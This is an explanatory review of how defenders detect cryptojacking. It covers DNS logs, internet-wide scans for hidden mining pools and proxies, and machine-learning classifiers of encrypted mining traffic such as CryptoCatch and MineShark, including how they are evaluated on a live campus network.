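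The connection still appears in the flow records. A defender can compare those with the DNS log to find connections to outside addresses that no recent lookup returned. Some harmless programs also use fixed addresses, so such a connection is worth investigating but isn't enough to identify a miner.

Passive DNS, a stored history of answers from many resolvers, can then supply the missing name, because an investigator can search it for all the names that have pointed to an address. The history can also connect an attacker's old and new domains. APNIC's *skidmap and malicious dns data mining* (2021) describes how a system called DNSMon did this for Skidmap, a family of mining malware. Analysts took web addresses from which victims had downloaded the malware, replaced the old domains with the suspected new ones, and downloaded nearly identical files. According to the article, DNSMon began blocking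 Skidmap's domains in May 2019, about four months before the security company Trend Micro reported on the malware. These domains distributed the mining program, so blocking them could prevent an infection but wouldn't necessarily cut off a miner already running.

Passive DNS is less useful for measuring cryptojacking itself. *Miners in the Cloud* (2022) used it to link 24 cloud providers with mining pools, but a link in DNS records doesn't show who was mining or whether they had permission.

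Encrypted DNS hides the content of a miner's DNS lookups. The miner sends its query to an outside resolver, either over an ordinary encrypted web connection (DNS over HTTPS) or over a dedicated one (DNS over TLS). The organisation's own resolver never receives the query, so it can't log, refuse or redirect it. Hynek (2023), in a doctoral thesis on encrypted DNS, calls visible domain names essential for detecting intrusions.

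The usual remedy is to force machines to use the organisation's resolver. Spectral's *Ensure That Cloud DNS Logging Is Enabled for All VPC Networks*, a security guideline for Google Cloud, recommends blocking outgoing DNS on port 53 and DNS over HTTPS on port 443. Blocking DNS over HTTPS is difficult because closing port 443 would also cut off most of the web. A defender can instead block the addresses of known encrypted resolvers, but that is another blocklist to maintain, and an attacker could set up a resolver that isn't on it. If a server needs only a few outside services, allowing only those is simpler. According to the guideline, Google Cloud's DNS logging is off by default, so a customer who hasn't turned it on can't search that log after an attack.

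AWS's GuardDuty raises a medium-severity alert when a server contacts a public resolver it hasn't used recently, with separate alerts for DNS over HTTPS and DNS over TLS. These alerts are based on flow logs, so they include the resolver but not the name the server looked up.

Attackers can also change domains faster than anyone can list them. *Encrypted and Covert DNS Queries for Botnets* (2019) describes malware that generates millions of random-looking domain names and tries to contact them, while the attacker registers only a handful. A public pool can't keep changing its domain this way, because its honest miners need a stable name. The short-lived names therefore have to lead to the attacker's own server or serve as aliases for a pool, and an alias still exposes the pool's real name to the resolver. A burst of lookups for unregistered names may also reveal the infected machines.

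Some services estimate the risk of domains that are too new to appear on a blocklist. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces machine learning domain reputation model to expand threat detection* describes a model that scores unfamiliar domains by their popularity, history and links to known malicious or cryptocurrency-related domains and addresses. Infoblox's *Enabling Preemptive Security for Google Cloud Workloads* advertises a similar service that looks for newly registered domains likely to be used in attacks. Both companies are describing their own products. A domain's age alone is weak evidence, because many legitimate businesses also register new domains.

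### False alarms

A person who visits a pool's website can trigger the same domain rule as a miner. A rule limited to the subdomains of mining servers would raise an alert for pool.supportxmr.com but not for supportxmr.com. However, it would miss any server whose subdomain isn't on the list.

Sou advises against using the *Crypto Census* list alone to block traffic or raise alerts on networks where people normally browse the web. The list is more useful combined with other evidence. One rule Sou suggests requires a file with a known mining program's name or location to have run in the five minutes before contact with a listed domain. Another requires unusually high processor or graphics card use in the same period, and a third requires the use of a common mining port. On a server that nobody uses for browsing, a lookup of a pool's name is much stronger evidence on its own.

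Researchers' active probing can trigger both blocklists and Stratum rules, because a program like Veselý and Žádník's catalogue contacts every mining server it lists. Security programs that check suspicious links may make similar lookups.

For authorised mining, AWS recommends a suppression rule that hides one type of alert for one server. Alerts from the customer's other machines still appear, but the rule would also hide alerts about a second miner that an intruder installed on the authorised server. If both miners used the same pool, their DNS queries would be identical, and the defender would need the wallet addresses in their pool logins to tell them apart.

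## Internet-wide scans for hidden pools and proxies

An unadvertised pool or proxy still has to answer miners, and it often can't distinguish a hijacked machine from a researcher who sends the same login, so researchers can find it by active probing. The largest such search covered the whole IPv4 internet in 2022.

### How a mining proxy works

A mining proxy behaves like a pool towards the hijacked machines and like a miner towards a real pool, called the upstream pool.

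1. The proxy logs in to the upstream pool with the attacker's wallet address and receives a job.
2. It passes the job to its miners and gives each one a different range of numbers to try, so that they don't repeat each other's work.
3. The miners send their shares to the proxy, which checks them and forwards them to the upstream pool.
4. The upstream pool credits the wallet address from step 1.

One connection to the upstream pool can serve up to 256 miners. The *go-proxy RFC* (2026), documentation for a small open-source proxy, explains this limit. The number that a miner varies is four bytes long, and the proxy fixes one of those bytes at a different value for each miner. A byte has 256 possible values, so 256 miners can share a job without trying the same numbers. Each miner still has about 16.8 million numbers to try, which would take the 16-core server from the earlier examples 48 minutes.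 A new job normally arrives long before that.

The XMRig project, whose mining program attackers often use, also publishes a proxy. According to its 2018 project page, 100,000 miners appear to the upstream pool as just 391, and a $5 virtual server can handle them. The developers wrote the proxy to handle donation traffic from their own users.

The factor of 256 applies only to the connection between the proxy and the upstream pool. Each hijacked machine still exchanges jobs and shares with the proxy over its own connection, so a proxy changes the destination and login of the mining traffic on the victim's network but doesn't reduce the amount. According to Akamai, a miner logs in to XMRig's proxy as "x" unless configured otherwise. A Monero address has 95 characters, so a readable login this short suggests a proxy, although some public pools also accept short account names.

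Keeping the wallet address on the proxy also protects the attacker's earnings. If malware connects directly to a public pool, researchers can extract the address from the malware and ask the pool to ban the account. With a proxy, the malware doesn't need to contain the address, and the attacker can change it on the server without updating the malware on infected machines.

### Private pools and simpler relays

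A private pool follows the blockchain itself, creates its own jobs and collects the block rewards directly, so it doesn't need an upstream pool and no public pool can ban it. A proxy is easier to run because its upstream pool does this work. Zhang and colleagues say private pools account for only a small part of the hash rate.

A simpler kind of relay forwards Stratum messages unchanged. It hides the upstream pool's address, but the victim's login still contains the wallet address. When Akamai found a campaign using such a relay, it searched public pools for the wallet address and found it at MoneroOcean. The campaign had earned 1.158 XMR, about $180, over at least four months.

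| Arrangement | Does the victim's traffic go to a known pool? | Does an unencrypted login contain the wallet? | Does the attacker need a blockchain node? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pool | Yes | Usually | No |
| Simple relay | No | Yes | No |
| Mining proxy | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Private pool | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

A mining proxy and a private pool can reply to a login in the same way, so telling them apart requires other messages. Akamai's researchers tested the server at custompool.xyz, from the campaign whose miner connected by IP address. They sent it valid and invalid messages and compared its replies, including the order of the fields, with those of XMRig's proxy and five public pools. XMRig's proxy returns an error when it receives an unknown method, while the pools ignore it. The server's replies matched the proxy's. The researchers then submitted a false result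 that passed the proxy's own check and went on to the upstream pool. The proxy relayed the pool's error message, which identified the pool as Nanopool. The researchers still didn't have the wallet address, so they couldn't estimate the number of victims or the profit.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil identified proxies from malware instead. They counted a miner as using a proxy if its wallet address had earned money at a known pool. This works only if the malware contains the wallet address, so their figures for proxy use probably miss attackers who kept the address on the proxy.

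### How the 2022 scan worked

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find stealthy pools without first having to find the malware that used them. They worked in six steps.

1. **Collect the handshakes.** Two researchers spent five days studying documentation, earlier papers and the traffic of popular mining programs. They wrote a first request for each of the Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero dialects.
2. **Find the likely ports.** This was the test of an internet provider's flow records described in the section on Stratum. They sent each pair of address and port six handshakes: three dialects, each with and without TLS. The records contained a sample of one packet in 1,000, which still produced an average of 21.4 million pairs a day.
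3. **Scan the IPv4 internet.** Testing every port on every address would have taken too long, so they chose the 32 ports that accounted for more than 80% of the mining activity in step 2. Eight servers looked for addresses with any of these ports open, from 3 to 26 November 2022, and the researchers then sent those addresses the handshakes.
4. **Match the responses.** They discarded any reply that wasn't JSON and compared the rest with the field names and error messages of known pools, as described earlier.
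5. **Look up the domains.** A passive DNS database, with records from April 2018 to November 2022, supplied the names that had pointed to each address.
6. **Remove the public pools.** A program opened the website at each registered domain and looked for words such as "pool", "miner" and "payout". If the site advertised a pool, the researchers removed its addresses and all the other domains on them.

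The error messages matter because a scanner can't have a valid account at every pool. A pool for the coin Ergo, for example, rejects a Monero address with "Invalid address", which is enough to identify the server as a pool. Matching the error text also excludes other servers that use JSON. Some of these send the request back unchanged, and Electrum servers return an unknown-method error.

Step 6 was accurate where there was a website to read, but only 654 of the 5,600 web addresses returned a valid page. The program labelled 112 of these as public pools. A manual check confirmed all 112 and found one public pool the program had missed, whose home page had no text. Everything else counted as stealthy, including every server without a working website. "Stealthy" means only that the researchers found no public advertisement, so a company's private pool for its own machines would also count.

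### How many pools it found

| Stage | Dates in 2022 | Services | IP addresses | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses from flow records | 24 May to 31 October | 5,534 | 1,221 | 13,317 |
| IPv4 scan | 3 to 26 November | 6,467 | 1,820 | 5,218 |
| Total without duplicates | | 7,629 | 2,113 | 17,488 |

Zhang and colleagues report 7,629 stealthy pools in 59 countries, but the number of separate operations is much smaller. The paper lists 1,806 services for the Bitcoin dialect, 2,214 for Ethereum and 3,609 for Monero, which add up to 7,629, so a server that answers in all three dialects seems to be counted three times. The 2,113 IP addresses are a better guide to the number of operations, although one operator can have several. The count also doesn't separate proxies from private pools.

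The domain count needs even more caution. According to the table, the IPv4 scan missed 293 addresses that the flow records had revealed, and those addresses appear to account for about 12,270 of the 17,488 domains, an average of about 42 each. Some attackers do use many domains, but the passive DNS records go back more than four years and hosting companies reassign addresses, so some of these names may have belonged to earlier customers who had nothing to do with mining.

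This could distort the figures on lifespan. Zhang and colleagues found that 33% of the stealthy pools' domains lasted less than a day and nearly half lasted fewer than ten days, while more than half of public pools' domains lasted over a year. They measured the time between the first and last lookup in the database, so a name that appeared only once counts as lasting less than a day. These are minimum lifespans for the names, and the servers behind them may last much longer. Even so, a blocklist updated once a month would miss many of the names.

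Filtering domain names by keyword wouldn't help much against stealthy pools either. Only 5.9% of their domains contained a mining term or the name of a popular coin, compared with 93.0% of public pools' domains.

### How many belong to attackers

Zhang and colleagues estimated how many of the pools were malicious by checking them on VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 antivirus engines. They report that 23.3% of the IP addresses had been flagged by at least one engine, but only 3.3% of the domains. They attribute the gap to the domains' short lives, which give security companies little time to notice them. The same gap would appear if the DNS history included unrelated names.

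The 23.3% also includes some addresses of public pools that the stealthy domains had previously pointed to. For the 2,113 stealthy addresses alone, the paper's breakdown gives 435, or 20.6%.

Flags probably miss many malicious servers. When the researchers grouped malicious pools that shared an IP address, a registered domain or an encryption key, they found 439 campaigns with 880 addresses, about 42% of the total. One of the largest campaigns belonged to the criminal group 8220 Gang and had 67 addresses, 131 domains and 2,130 malware samples. A second 8220 Gang campaign shared none of these identifiers with the first, so grouping can miss connections too. It can also create false ones if unrelated customers share a server.

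The other pools aren't necessarily criminal. China accounted for 22% of the stealthy pools, and almost 95% of those were in Hong Kong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mainland China's restrictions on mining, which give people a reason to hide even when they mine on their own machines.

### How well the hiding worked

Stealthy pools were much harder for security companies to recognise. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, 82.5% of public pools' IP addresses had a malicious label, compared with 23.3% for stealthy pools. The difference was even larger for domains, with 91.6% of public pools' domains labelled malicious or suspicious, compared with 4.6% for stealthy pools. This is partly because some security products flag public pools simply for being pools.

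The paper examines three tactics more closely. The first is moving from a public pool to the attacker's own server. One campaign's domain was an alias for a public pool in 2020, then pointed to that pool's IP address, and by 2022 pointed to a server that the attacker controlled. Across all the campaigns, the share using aliases fell from 9.6% in 2018 to 2.1% in 2022, while the share with their own servers rose from 84.1% to 98.2%. This trend is less convincing because the researchers selected the campaigns by finding their servers in 2022, so an attacker who still relied only on aliases to public pools would not be in the sample.

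The second tactic is using existing botnets to spread the malware. It was most common among the busiest campaigns. Of the top 100 by DNS requests, 43% used a botnet, compared with 5.4% of those below the top 200. Using a botnet helps an attacker replace lost machines but does not hide the mining traffic.

TLS is the third, and Zhang and colleagues consider it the most effective. About half of the stealthy pools supported it, and VirusTotal had labelled only 9.6% of those as malicious. This doesn't establish that encryption kept the rate low, however. VirusTotal's labels come partly from running malware in isolation and recording the addresses it contacts, which encryption doesn't hide. The pools with TLS may also have had more customers who were mining legally and wanted privacy.

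Many operators set up TLS carelessly. Of 757 encrypted services still active on 10 November 2022, 66.5% used self-signed certificates and 7.1% used expired ones. Many of the self-signed certificates listed the server's name as "localhost", and a few listed it as "mining.pool". A network sensor can read these names if the connection uses TLS 1.2.

### What the hijacked machines earned

Zhang and colleagues also found nine expired campaign domains and registered them. In December 2022 they ran a server that accepted logins from miners and replied that the domain had changed hands, without giving them any work. Six of the domains received logins, from 1,796 victims in 44 countries. The victims had presumably not noticed the malware, which was still trying to reach servers its operators had abandoned.

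One domain received 11.9 million requests from 609 victims, an average of one every 2.3 minutes from each victim. A miner that can't get work and retries this often may be easier to notice than one that is mining normally.

To estimate what the machines could have earned, the researchers assumed that each made 1,000 guesses a second and mined continuously from its first login to the end of the month. The estimate came to $1,270 for the month, 93% of it from two domains. Registering the domains and renting a server cost about $45, so the paper reports a 2,750% return on investment. That figure leaves out what the original attackers had already spent to infect the machines, so it is a poor guide to how profitable cryptojacking is as a business.

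A second estimate used DNS records for 134 campaigns that mined only with the Monero dialect. Their estimated combined earnings for November 2022 were $84,836, from more than 200,000 victims. The paper's claim that criminals could earn over $1 million a year is based on this total, so it covers all 134 campaigns. The average campaign would have made about $630 a month.

### What the scan could not find

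Nearly a fifth of the mining activity in the flow records used ports other than the 32 scanned, and those records came from a single internet provider. The IPv4 scan failed to find 293 addresses, or 24% of those from the earlier stage. This gives a rough idea of how much the scan missed, though some of those servers may have shut down before November. The scan also excluded IPv6 and networks listed as not allowing scanning, and it didn't send the WebSocket handshakes that browser miners use.

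A scan would also miss a server that doesn't reply to unknown clients. To see how common such servers are, Shi and colleagues probed 149 known mining addresses: 124 from public pools, 16 from proxies and 9 from private pools. All but two replied, if only with an error. The other two belonged to browser-mining services, which seem to reply only to a registered key. This is good evidence that ordinary mining software replies to unknown clients, but the researchers had installed all the private pools and most of the proxies themselves, with default settings. They found that some private-pool software can refuse particular miners or limit the number of connections, and a careful attacker might use those options. Scans would also miss malware that uses its own protocol. Zhang and colleagues think this is rare, because the attacker would have to modify both the miner and the pool, and TLS already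 defeats payload inspection with less effort.

The results are also four years old. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, during the study, so many of the services that used its dialect have probably closed or moved to other coins. Shi and colleagues' test is more recent, but it covered addresses they already knew, so it doesn't update the count.

The number of servers also doesn't show how much illicit mining passes through them. A proxy may serve ten machines or ten thousand, and the upstream pool's statistics combine its work with everyone else's. Studies of malware come closer to measuring this. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2014 that found unpublished pools in 26% of its samples of bitcoin-mining malware, though such figures depend on which malware the researchers collected.

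## Laboratory tests on encrypted mining traffic

When a miner uses TLS, a network sensor can't read the Stratum messages, including the wallet address, jobs and share difficulty. But it can still record the addresses and ports of both machines, how long the connection lasts, and the size, direction and timing of every packet. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise mining from these measurements, mostly in laboratories where they ran the miners themselves and so knew which traffic came from mining.

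### What TLS leaves visible

The server name and certificate sent at the start of a TLS connection don't reliably identify mining. Xi and colleagues checked the pools that received encrypted mining traffic from their university's network. Of these, 69.2% used TLS 1.3, which hides the certificate. Half of the pools using TLS 1.2 had no recognisable mining term in the certificate's list of names, so certificates exposed only about 15% of all the pools.

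Packet sizes are more useful because TLS adds nearly the same number of bytes to every message, so short messages stay short and messages of equal length usually stay equal. TLS 1.3 allows programs to pad their messages, but few need to. In the unencrypted example from the section on Stratum, a job took 302 bytes, a share 217, a confirmation 105 and an acknowledgement 66. Encryption makes the first three somewhat larger, but the same sequence of sizes still repeats with every share.

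Exact packet sizes depend on the coin and the pool. In Shi and colleagues' recordings for CryptoCatch, more than half of the mining packets were 105 to 110 bytes, compared with under 10% of ordinary packets. A rule based on that range would work less well on the example above, where only about a quarter of the packets fall within it.

Small packets alone don't identify a miner, either. For *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019), Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues recorded a laptop's network traffic while it mined and while it ran ordinary programs. The table shows the median size of incoming packets and the median gap between them, without a VPN.

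| Activity | Packet size (bytes) | Gap between packets (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining Monero | 131 | 13.97 |
| Mining Bitcoin | 125 | 0.29 |
| Skype call | 136 | 0.019 |
| Office work | 1,434 | 0.00012 |
| YouTube video | 1,434 | 0.000001 |

Skype's packets were about the same size as the Monero miner's but arrived roughly 750 times as often. The Monero miner took more than four hours to receive 832 packets. The Bitcoin miner's packets came in bursts, so the median gap between them was short, but the average gap was 9.7 seconds. A classifier therefore has to use packet size and timing together, over more than one exchange.

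Flow records list only totals, but the totals still reflect some of the traffic's regularity. Suppose a miner sends only 217-byte shares and 66-byte acknowledgements, and the record for one hour shows 270 outgoing packets and 35,940 bytes. Only 120 shares and 150 acknowledgements fit those totals. For most other connections, no whole number of shares would fit. A detector can test for mining this way, though it has to allow for lost packets and messages that vary slightly in length.

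### The early classifiers

Caprolu and colleagues used their recordings to build Crypto-Aegis. For each packet, it measures the size and the time since the previous packet, then calculates the average and spread of both over five packets. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, then labels the packet.

Crypto-Aegis reached an F1 score of 0.96. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

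F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On incoming traffic, it flagged 97.3% of the cryptocurrency packets and 3.4% of the others. These figures include traffic from full nodes, which download the blockchain and send far more data than miners do.

A VPN made individual currencies harder to identify. For Bitcoin miners, recall on incoming packets fell from 98.5% to 77% with one VPN service. But Caprolu and colleagues report that in most of the errors the classifier mistook one cryptocurrency for another, which matters little to a defender who only wants to find miners.

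Their test was probably too easy because they divided the packets at random between training and testing. Neighbouring packets share most of the same five-packet averages, so many test packets had near-copies in the training data.

Pastor, Mozo and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Encrypted Cryptomining Malware Connections With Machine and Deep Learning*, separated training and test data more carefully. They ran four one-hour experiments, each with three machines mining Monero. They trained their models on two of the experiments and tested them on the other two. The background traffic came from a commercial traffic generator in the training runs and from real web, video and file-sharing programs in the test runs. They estimated that about one example in 5,000 was mining traffic.

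Pastor and colleagues' classifiers used 51 statistics about each connection and ignored addresses and port numbers. These statistics worked better than eight simpler measures, such as packets per second and the ratio of incoming to outgoing data. Random forests and neural networks also did better than simpler models. However, the researchers tested only Monero and two mining programs with default connection settings. They computed new statistics as packets arrived, so thousands of examples came from a handful of miners.

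Two later systems relied mainly on timing. MineHunter (2021), as Xi and colleagues describe it, compares the timing of a connection's packets with that of new blocks in the currency's blockchain, since each new block should bring the miner a new job. This method needs no training data, but it works less well on miners that exchange few messages.

CJ-Sniffer (2022) first filters connections by packet size, then compares the gaps between incoming packets with those in known mining samples. It flags a connection if the two distributions are similar enough. A miner's speed and choice of pool both affect the gaps, so two miners can produce quite different distributions. Adding more samples helps detect more of these miners but also increases the chance that a harmless connection matches one of the samples.

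### How CryptoCatch works

CryptoCatch (2026) reports an F1 of 0.99 for separating mining from other traffic and 99.39% accuracy in naming the currency. Shi and colleagues recorded traffic from virtual machines mining Bitcoin, Monero, Ethereum Classic, EthereumPoW, EthereumFair, Conflux and Ravencoin. They added traffic from browser scripts mining Monero and a public recording of a mining program that earlier researchers had used to imitate malware, for a total of 766,001 mining packets. For ordinary traffic, they took 803,334 packets from CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset that represents the activity of 25 users.

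The system works as follows:

1. It sorts the packets by connection and cuts each connection into windows of ten packets.
2. It calculates statistics for each window, such as the total length of the packets, the number of peaks in their sizes, and how evenly the sizes are spread.
3. XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, labels the window as mining or not.
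4. A second XGBoost model estimates which currency the miner is working on.
5. The system actively probes the suspected servers and adds confirmed pools to a blocklist.

Ten packets would cover a little over a minute of traffic from the 16-core server in the earlier examples. According to Shi and colleagues, windows of eight to twelve packets work about equally well. Windows of fewer than five lose the regular rhythm, and windows of more than fifteen blur the bursts.

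The first classifier used 231 statistics, but the ten most important gave the same recall, 0.99, with an F1 of 0.971. Calculating only those ten took 64% less time. The two most influential come from fitting a mathematical model of random motion to the packet sizes. It is hard to say what property of mining they capture, so it is hard to predict whether they would work on another network.

In the probing test described in the previous section, 147 of 149 known pool addresses replied, so step 5 should confirm most of the pools the classifier flags.

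### Why CryptoCatch's scores may be too high

About half of the packets in the main test came from miners. Precision and the F1 score would be lower on a network where mining is rare.

The background traffic is a more serious problem. It was recorded on a different network, several years before the mining traffic and before TLS 1.3 was finalized. A classifier could score well by learning differences between the two networks that have nothing to do with mining. Recording both kinds of traffic on the same network at the same time would avoid this.

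The researchers used four fifths of the data for training and one fifth for testing, but don't specify whether they kept all windows from one connection in the same set. The mining recordings contain roughly 76,600 windows, many from the same long connections. If they split the windows at random, about 96% of the test windows would have at least one neighbouring window in the training set. The classifier could then recognise a connection it had already seen, which is much easier than recognising a new miner.

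The 99.39% accuracy in naming the currency has a similar weakness, because each currency except Monero was mined through only one pool. The classifier may have learned how a particular program and pool behave when mining Ravencoin, for example, and might do worse with a different pool. It can't have relied on the pool alone, though, since four of the currencies shared one.

Shi and colleagues also ran a test that avoids some of these problems. They captured six hours of encrypted traffic on their campus network, containing 150 mining streams and 27,924 ordinary ones. They chose a sensitive setting that had caught 99% of the mining in the main dataset, but it caught only 132 of the 150 streams, or 88%. The 99% is a share of ten-packet windows and the 88% is a share of whole streams, but a whole stream should if anything be easier to recognise.

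The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.85% of the ordinary streams, about 1,075. Active probing removed all of these false alarms. It couldn't recover the 18 missed miners, because CryptoCatch probes only the servers that its classifier flags. A less sensitive setting missed 20, so adjusting the threshold made little difference. The 88% is probably a better guide to performance on a new network than the 99%, though it still comes from one campus on one day.

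### MineShark against disguised traffic

CryptoCatch's tests didn't include miners that deliberately disguise their traffic. Xi and colleagues did include them when they compared MineShark with four earlier classifiers on the same recordings: Crypto-Aegis, MineHunter, CJ-Sniffer and IoT-Light (2022), which also uses statistics about packet size and timing.

The researchers recorded 243 mining connections through four encrypted proxies and one VPN, all tools that people use to get around internet censorship. Unlike a mining proxy, these tools relay any kind of traffic and don't combine miners' work. Some add random padding to messages, and some insert extra packets.

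The researchers also made 48 hours of recordings with a program designed to confuse mining classifiers. The program inserted dummy packets and padded the real ones, and in two thirds of the recordings it also split packets. An earlier study had found that combining all three techniques was the most effective way to evade detection.

The table shows recall, with the false positive rate in brackets.

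| Test | CJ-Sniffer | MineHunter | IoT-Light | Crypto-Aegis | MineShark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mining | 84.4% (2.4%) | 76.5% (9.2%) | 98.9% (3.2%) | 87.9% (0.7%) | 94.8% (0.3%) |
| Proxied mining, absent from training | 14.8% (2.4%) | 78.8% (9.2%) | 89.7% (85.2%) | 67.0% (0.7%) | 97.3% (0.3%) |
| Proxied mining, included in training | 40.7% (1.5%) | No training stage | 94.8% (6.8%) | 96.7% (2.5%) | 98.9% (0.1%) |
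| Dummy packets and padding | 38.4% (1.5%) | 78.6% (3.3%) | 92.4% (94.1%) | 98.7% (2.5%) | 98.8% (0.1%) |
| Dummy packets, padding and splitting | 33.1% (1.5%) | 75.7% (3.3%) | 45.4% (87.4%) | 89.1% (2.5%) | 90.5% (0.1%) |

None of the classifiers trained on the traffic in the last two rows. By then, however, all except MineHunter had trained on proxied mining.

MineShark's biggest advantage was on proxied mining traffic that was not in its training data. It caught 97.3%, while Crypto-Aegis caught 67.0% and CJ-Sniffer only 14.8%. CJ-Sniffer missed most of it because padding defeated its size filter and the disguises changed the gaps between packets. IoT-Light caught 89.7% but also flagged 85.2% of the harmless traffic, so it barely distinguished the two. Xi and colleagues attribute this to how IoT-Light converts measurements into whole numbers, because the conversion changes with the mix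 of test data.

MineShark had higher recall on proxied mining than on ordinary mining, but this doesn't mean that a proxy makes a miner easier to find, because the proxied recordings came from less varied hardware. The ordinary recordings came from hardware ranging from Raspberry Pis to machines with several graphics cards, and the fastest mined more than 125 times as fast as the slowest.

After training on proxied traffic, Crypto-Aegis nearly matched MineShark's recall, even when the traffic was most heavily disguised, but its false positive rate was 25 times MineShark's. When the researchers tested Crypto-Aegis on a separate sample of traffic from their university's internet connection, more than 30% of the results were alarms. In practice, the two trained systems therefore differ mainly in how many false alarms they raise, which matters a great deal on a busy network.

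The comparison warrants some caution because MineShark's developers ran it and wrote their own versions of Crypto-Aegis and CJ-Sniffer from the published descriptions. The original programs might perform differently. The VPN recordings also contained only mining traffic. If other programs shared the VPN, their packets would mix with the miner's in a single encrypted flow, making the mining harder to detect.

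### Why the order of messages survives

MineShark represents each window as a table with four rows. Two rows contain the sizes of incoming and outgoing packets, and two contain the time gaps between them. The columns keep the packets in order, with 50 packets for each direction. The 16-core server in the earlier examples would take about eleven minutes to send 50 packets. A convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to find patterns in images, then searches the table for repeated sequences.

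A miner has to receive a job before it can work on it, and the pool can confirm a share only after receiving it. TCP acknowledgements add more regularity between these messages. The usual disguises change individual packets but leave much of this sequence in place:

- Padding makes a share larger, but a confirmation still follows it.
- A dummy packet pushes the later packets along by one place, but their order relative to each other stays the same.
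- Splitting turns one packet into several, which disrupts the sequence more, but the pieces still come before the reply.

This explanation fits the results, since splitting was the only change that reduced MineShark's recall by much. Xi and colleagues also built a simpler backup model from statistics about groups of packets, and its results give some further support. It caught 97.5% of mining after training on proxied traffic, but only 18.1% when they added dummy packets, padding and splitting.

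However, Crypto-Aegis also relies on averages and still caught 89.1% in the same test. Some of MineShark's advantage may therefore come from its larger model or other design details. A more direct test of whether packet order matters would be to shuffle the packets within each window and measure how far recall falls.

The recall figures are for single windows, and MineShark treats a connection as suspicious if any one window looks like mining. The example server would produce about ten windows in two hours, so a miner missed in one window may be caught in a later one. But the same disguise affects every window, so if it prevents detection in one, it may do so in the others.

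Xi and colleagues did not test MineShark against an attacker who studies the model and shapes traffic to fool it. They argue that this would be difficult on a live network, because the attacker would have to predict the detector's responses and reproduce the chosen pattern despite changing network delays. They suggest running several different models at once as a defence. They have published MineShark's code and much of its data, so an attacker could build a similar model to practise on. The 90.5% result applies to one generic disguise, and a disguise designed for MineShark might evade detection more often.

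### A protocol is easier to change than a mining algorithm

All the classifiers above except MineHunter depend mainly on how miners and pools exchange messages. An attacker who controls both the miners and their server can replace Stratum with a different protocol, though they can't change Monero's hash function because the network would reject the results. The new protocol could use different message sizes, and the server wouldn't have to confirm every share, so the sequence that MineShark learned could disappear.

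So far, attackers seem to have had little reason to do this. Zhang and colleagues think custom protocols are rare. Shi and colleagues say that mainstream mining programs such as XMRig support TLS but can't disguise their traffic, and that only a few illegal miners use private software that can. This evidence is incomplete because well-disguised miners are less likely to appear in researchers' data. More attackers might adopt custom protocols if classifiers became common enough to reduce their earnings.

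A new protocol would still have to deliver new work after each block. MineHunter relies on this feature, and its recall stayed between 75.7% and 78.8% in all the tests with disguised traffic. That was partly luck, because the disguises added packets, which made it more likely that one would arrive soon after a new block. A feature that is hard to remove also doesn't necessarily make a detector accurate. MineHunter missed almost a quarter of ordinary mining and wrongly flagged 9.2% of harmless traffic in the same test.

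Software on the infected machine can look for the mining calculation, which a new network protocol doesn't change. But Shi and colleagues point out that miners can limit their processor use to avoid attention, and that installing detection software on every device is expensive. A network sensor can monitor many machines at once, including those without detection software.

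## Results from live networks

Xi and colleagues ran MineShark on their university's internet connection, which carried an average of 7 gigabits a second and 3.2 million simultaneous connections. Split into windows of fifty packets, the traffic came to about 10,000 windows a second, or 864 million a day. Even a false positive rate of 0.1%, MineShark's best in the laboratory, would produce about 864,000 false alarms a day.

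Correct alarms would be much rarer. The 16-core server in the earlier examples takes about eleven minutes to fill a window, so it produces about 130 windows a day. If ten such servers were mining on the campus and the classifier caught every window, it would raise about 1,300 correct alarms a day, or one for every 660 false ones.

The detector also has to keep up with the traffic. One terabyte of storage holds only 13 minutes of traffic from a full 10 Gbps link, so recording everything and analysing it later isn't practical. IoT-Light, one of the classifiers in the laboratory comparison, takes a tenth of a second per window and would need a thousand parallel copies to handle 10,000 windows a second. MineShark's model could process about 12,500 windows a second on ordinary processors, which left little room for busy periods. A graphics card made it almost 13 times faster. With that card and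 five processor cores, MineShark analysed 99.8% of the traffic and lost the rest during bursts.

### How MineShark sorts its alarms

Xi and colleagues automated most of the checking:

1. The classifier labels each window. One positive window is enough to make a connection suspicious, and a keyword search of its next few packets can confirm unencrypted mining immediately.
2. MineShark groups suspicious connections by their outside address and links addresses that share a domain.
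3. It discards addresses whose visits look mostly harmless. A visit counts as harmless if only one of its windows looked like mining, and MineShark drops an address if more than 90% of its suspicious visits were harmless.
4. It ranks the remaining addresses by how long their connections last, how closely the traffic resembles mining, and how few campus addresses use them at the same time.
5. It actively probes suspicious addresses.
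6. About every six weeks, the model trains again on mining it had trouble recognising and on harmless traffic it had mistaken for mining.

Step 3 works because a popular website gets so many visits that a few resemble mining by chance, while a miner's connection to its pool keeps producing positive windows. In a test on labelled addresses, more than 98% of the harmless ones had no visit with a second positive window, and 98% of the risky ones fell below the 90% cut-off.

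This step reduced the daily workload from the order of 100,000 alarms to about 100 addresses. Part of the reduction comes from counting addresses instead of connections, since one popular website can trigger thousands of alarms.

The ranking in step 4 relies on clear differences between miners and most other suspicious traffic. The average mining connection lasted 1.9 hours, while 74% of suspicious connections ended within ten minutes. No more than two campus addresses used the same pool at once, but most harmless destinations had more than two simultaneous visitors. If malware connected fifty infected machines to one proxy, the proxy would look more like a popular service and could rank lower, although its long connections and high scores would still raise its rank.

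One case from the campus network shows why MineShark doesn't rely on probing alone. MineShark found unencrypted mining at one address, looked up the address's domain, and discovered two more mining servers under related names. Two days later, the classifier flagged encrypted connections to a fourth address. The first probe of that server got no answer because of a mistake in the probe's TLS settings. But the address belonged to the same domain, so MineShark tried the ports it had seen on the first server and got a reply. Without the link to the domain, the server might have stayed on the list of unconfirmed addresses.

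These searches also found servers that no campus machine had contacted yet, so the university could block them in advance. The list of these servers was about 69% longer than the list of pool addresses seen in the traffic.

### How the model changed on the live network

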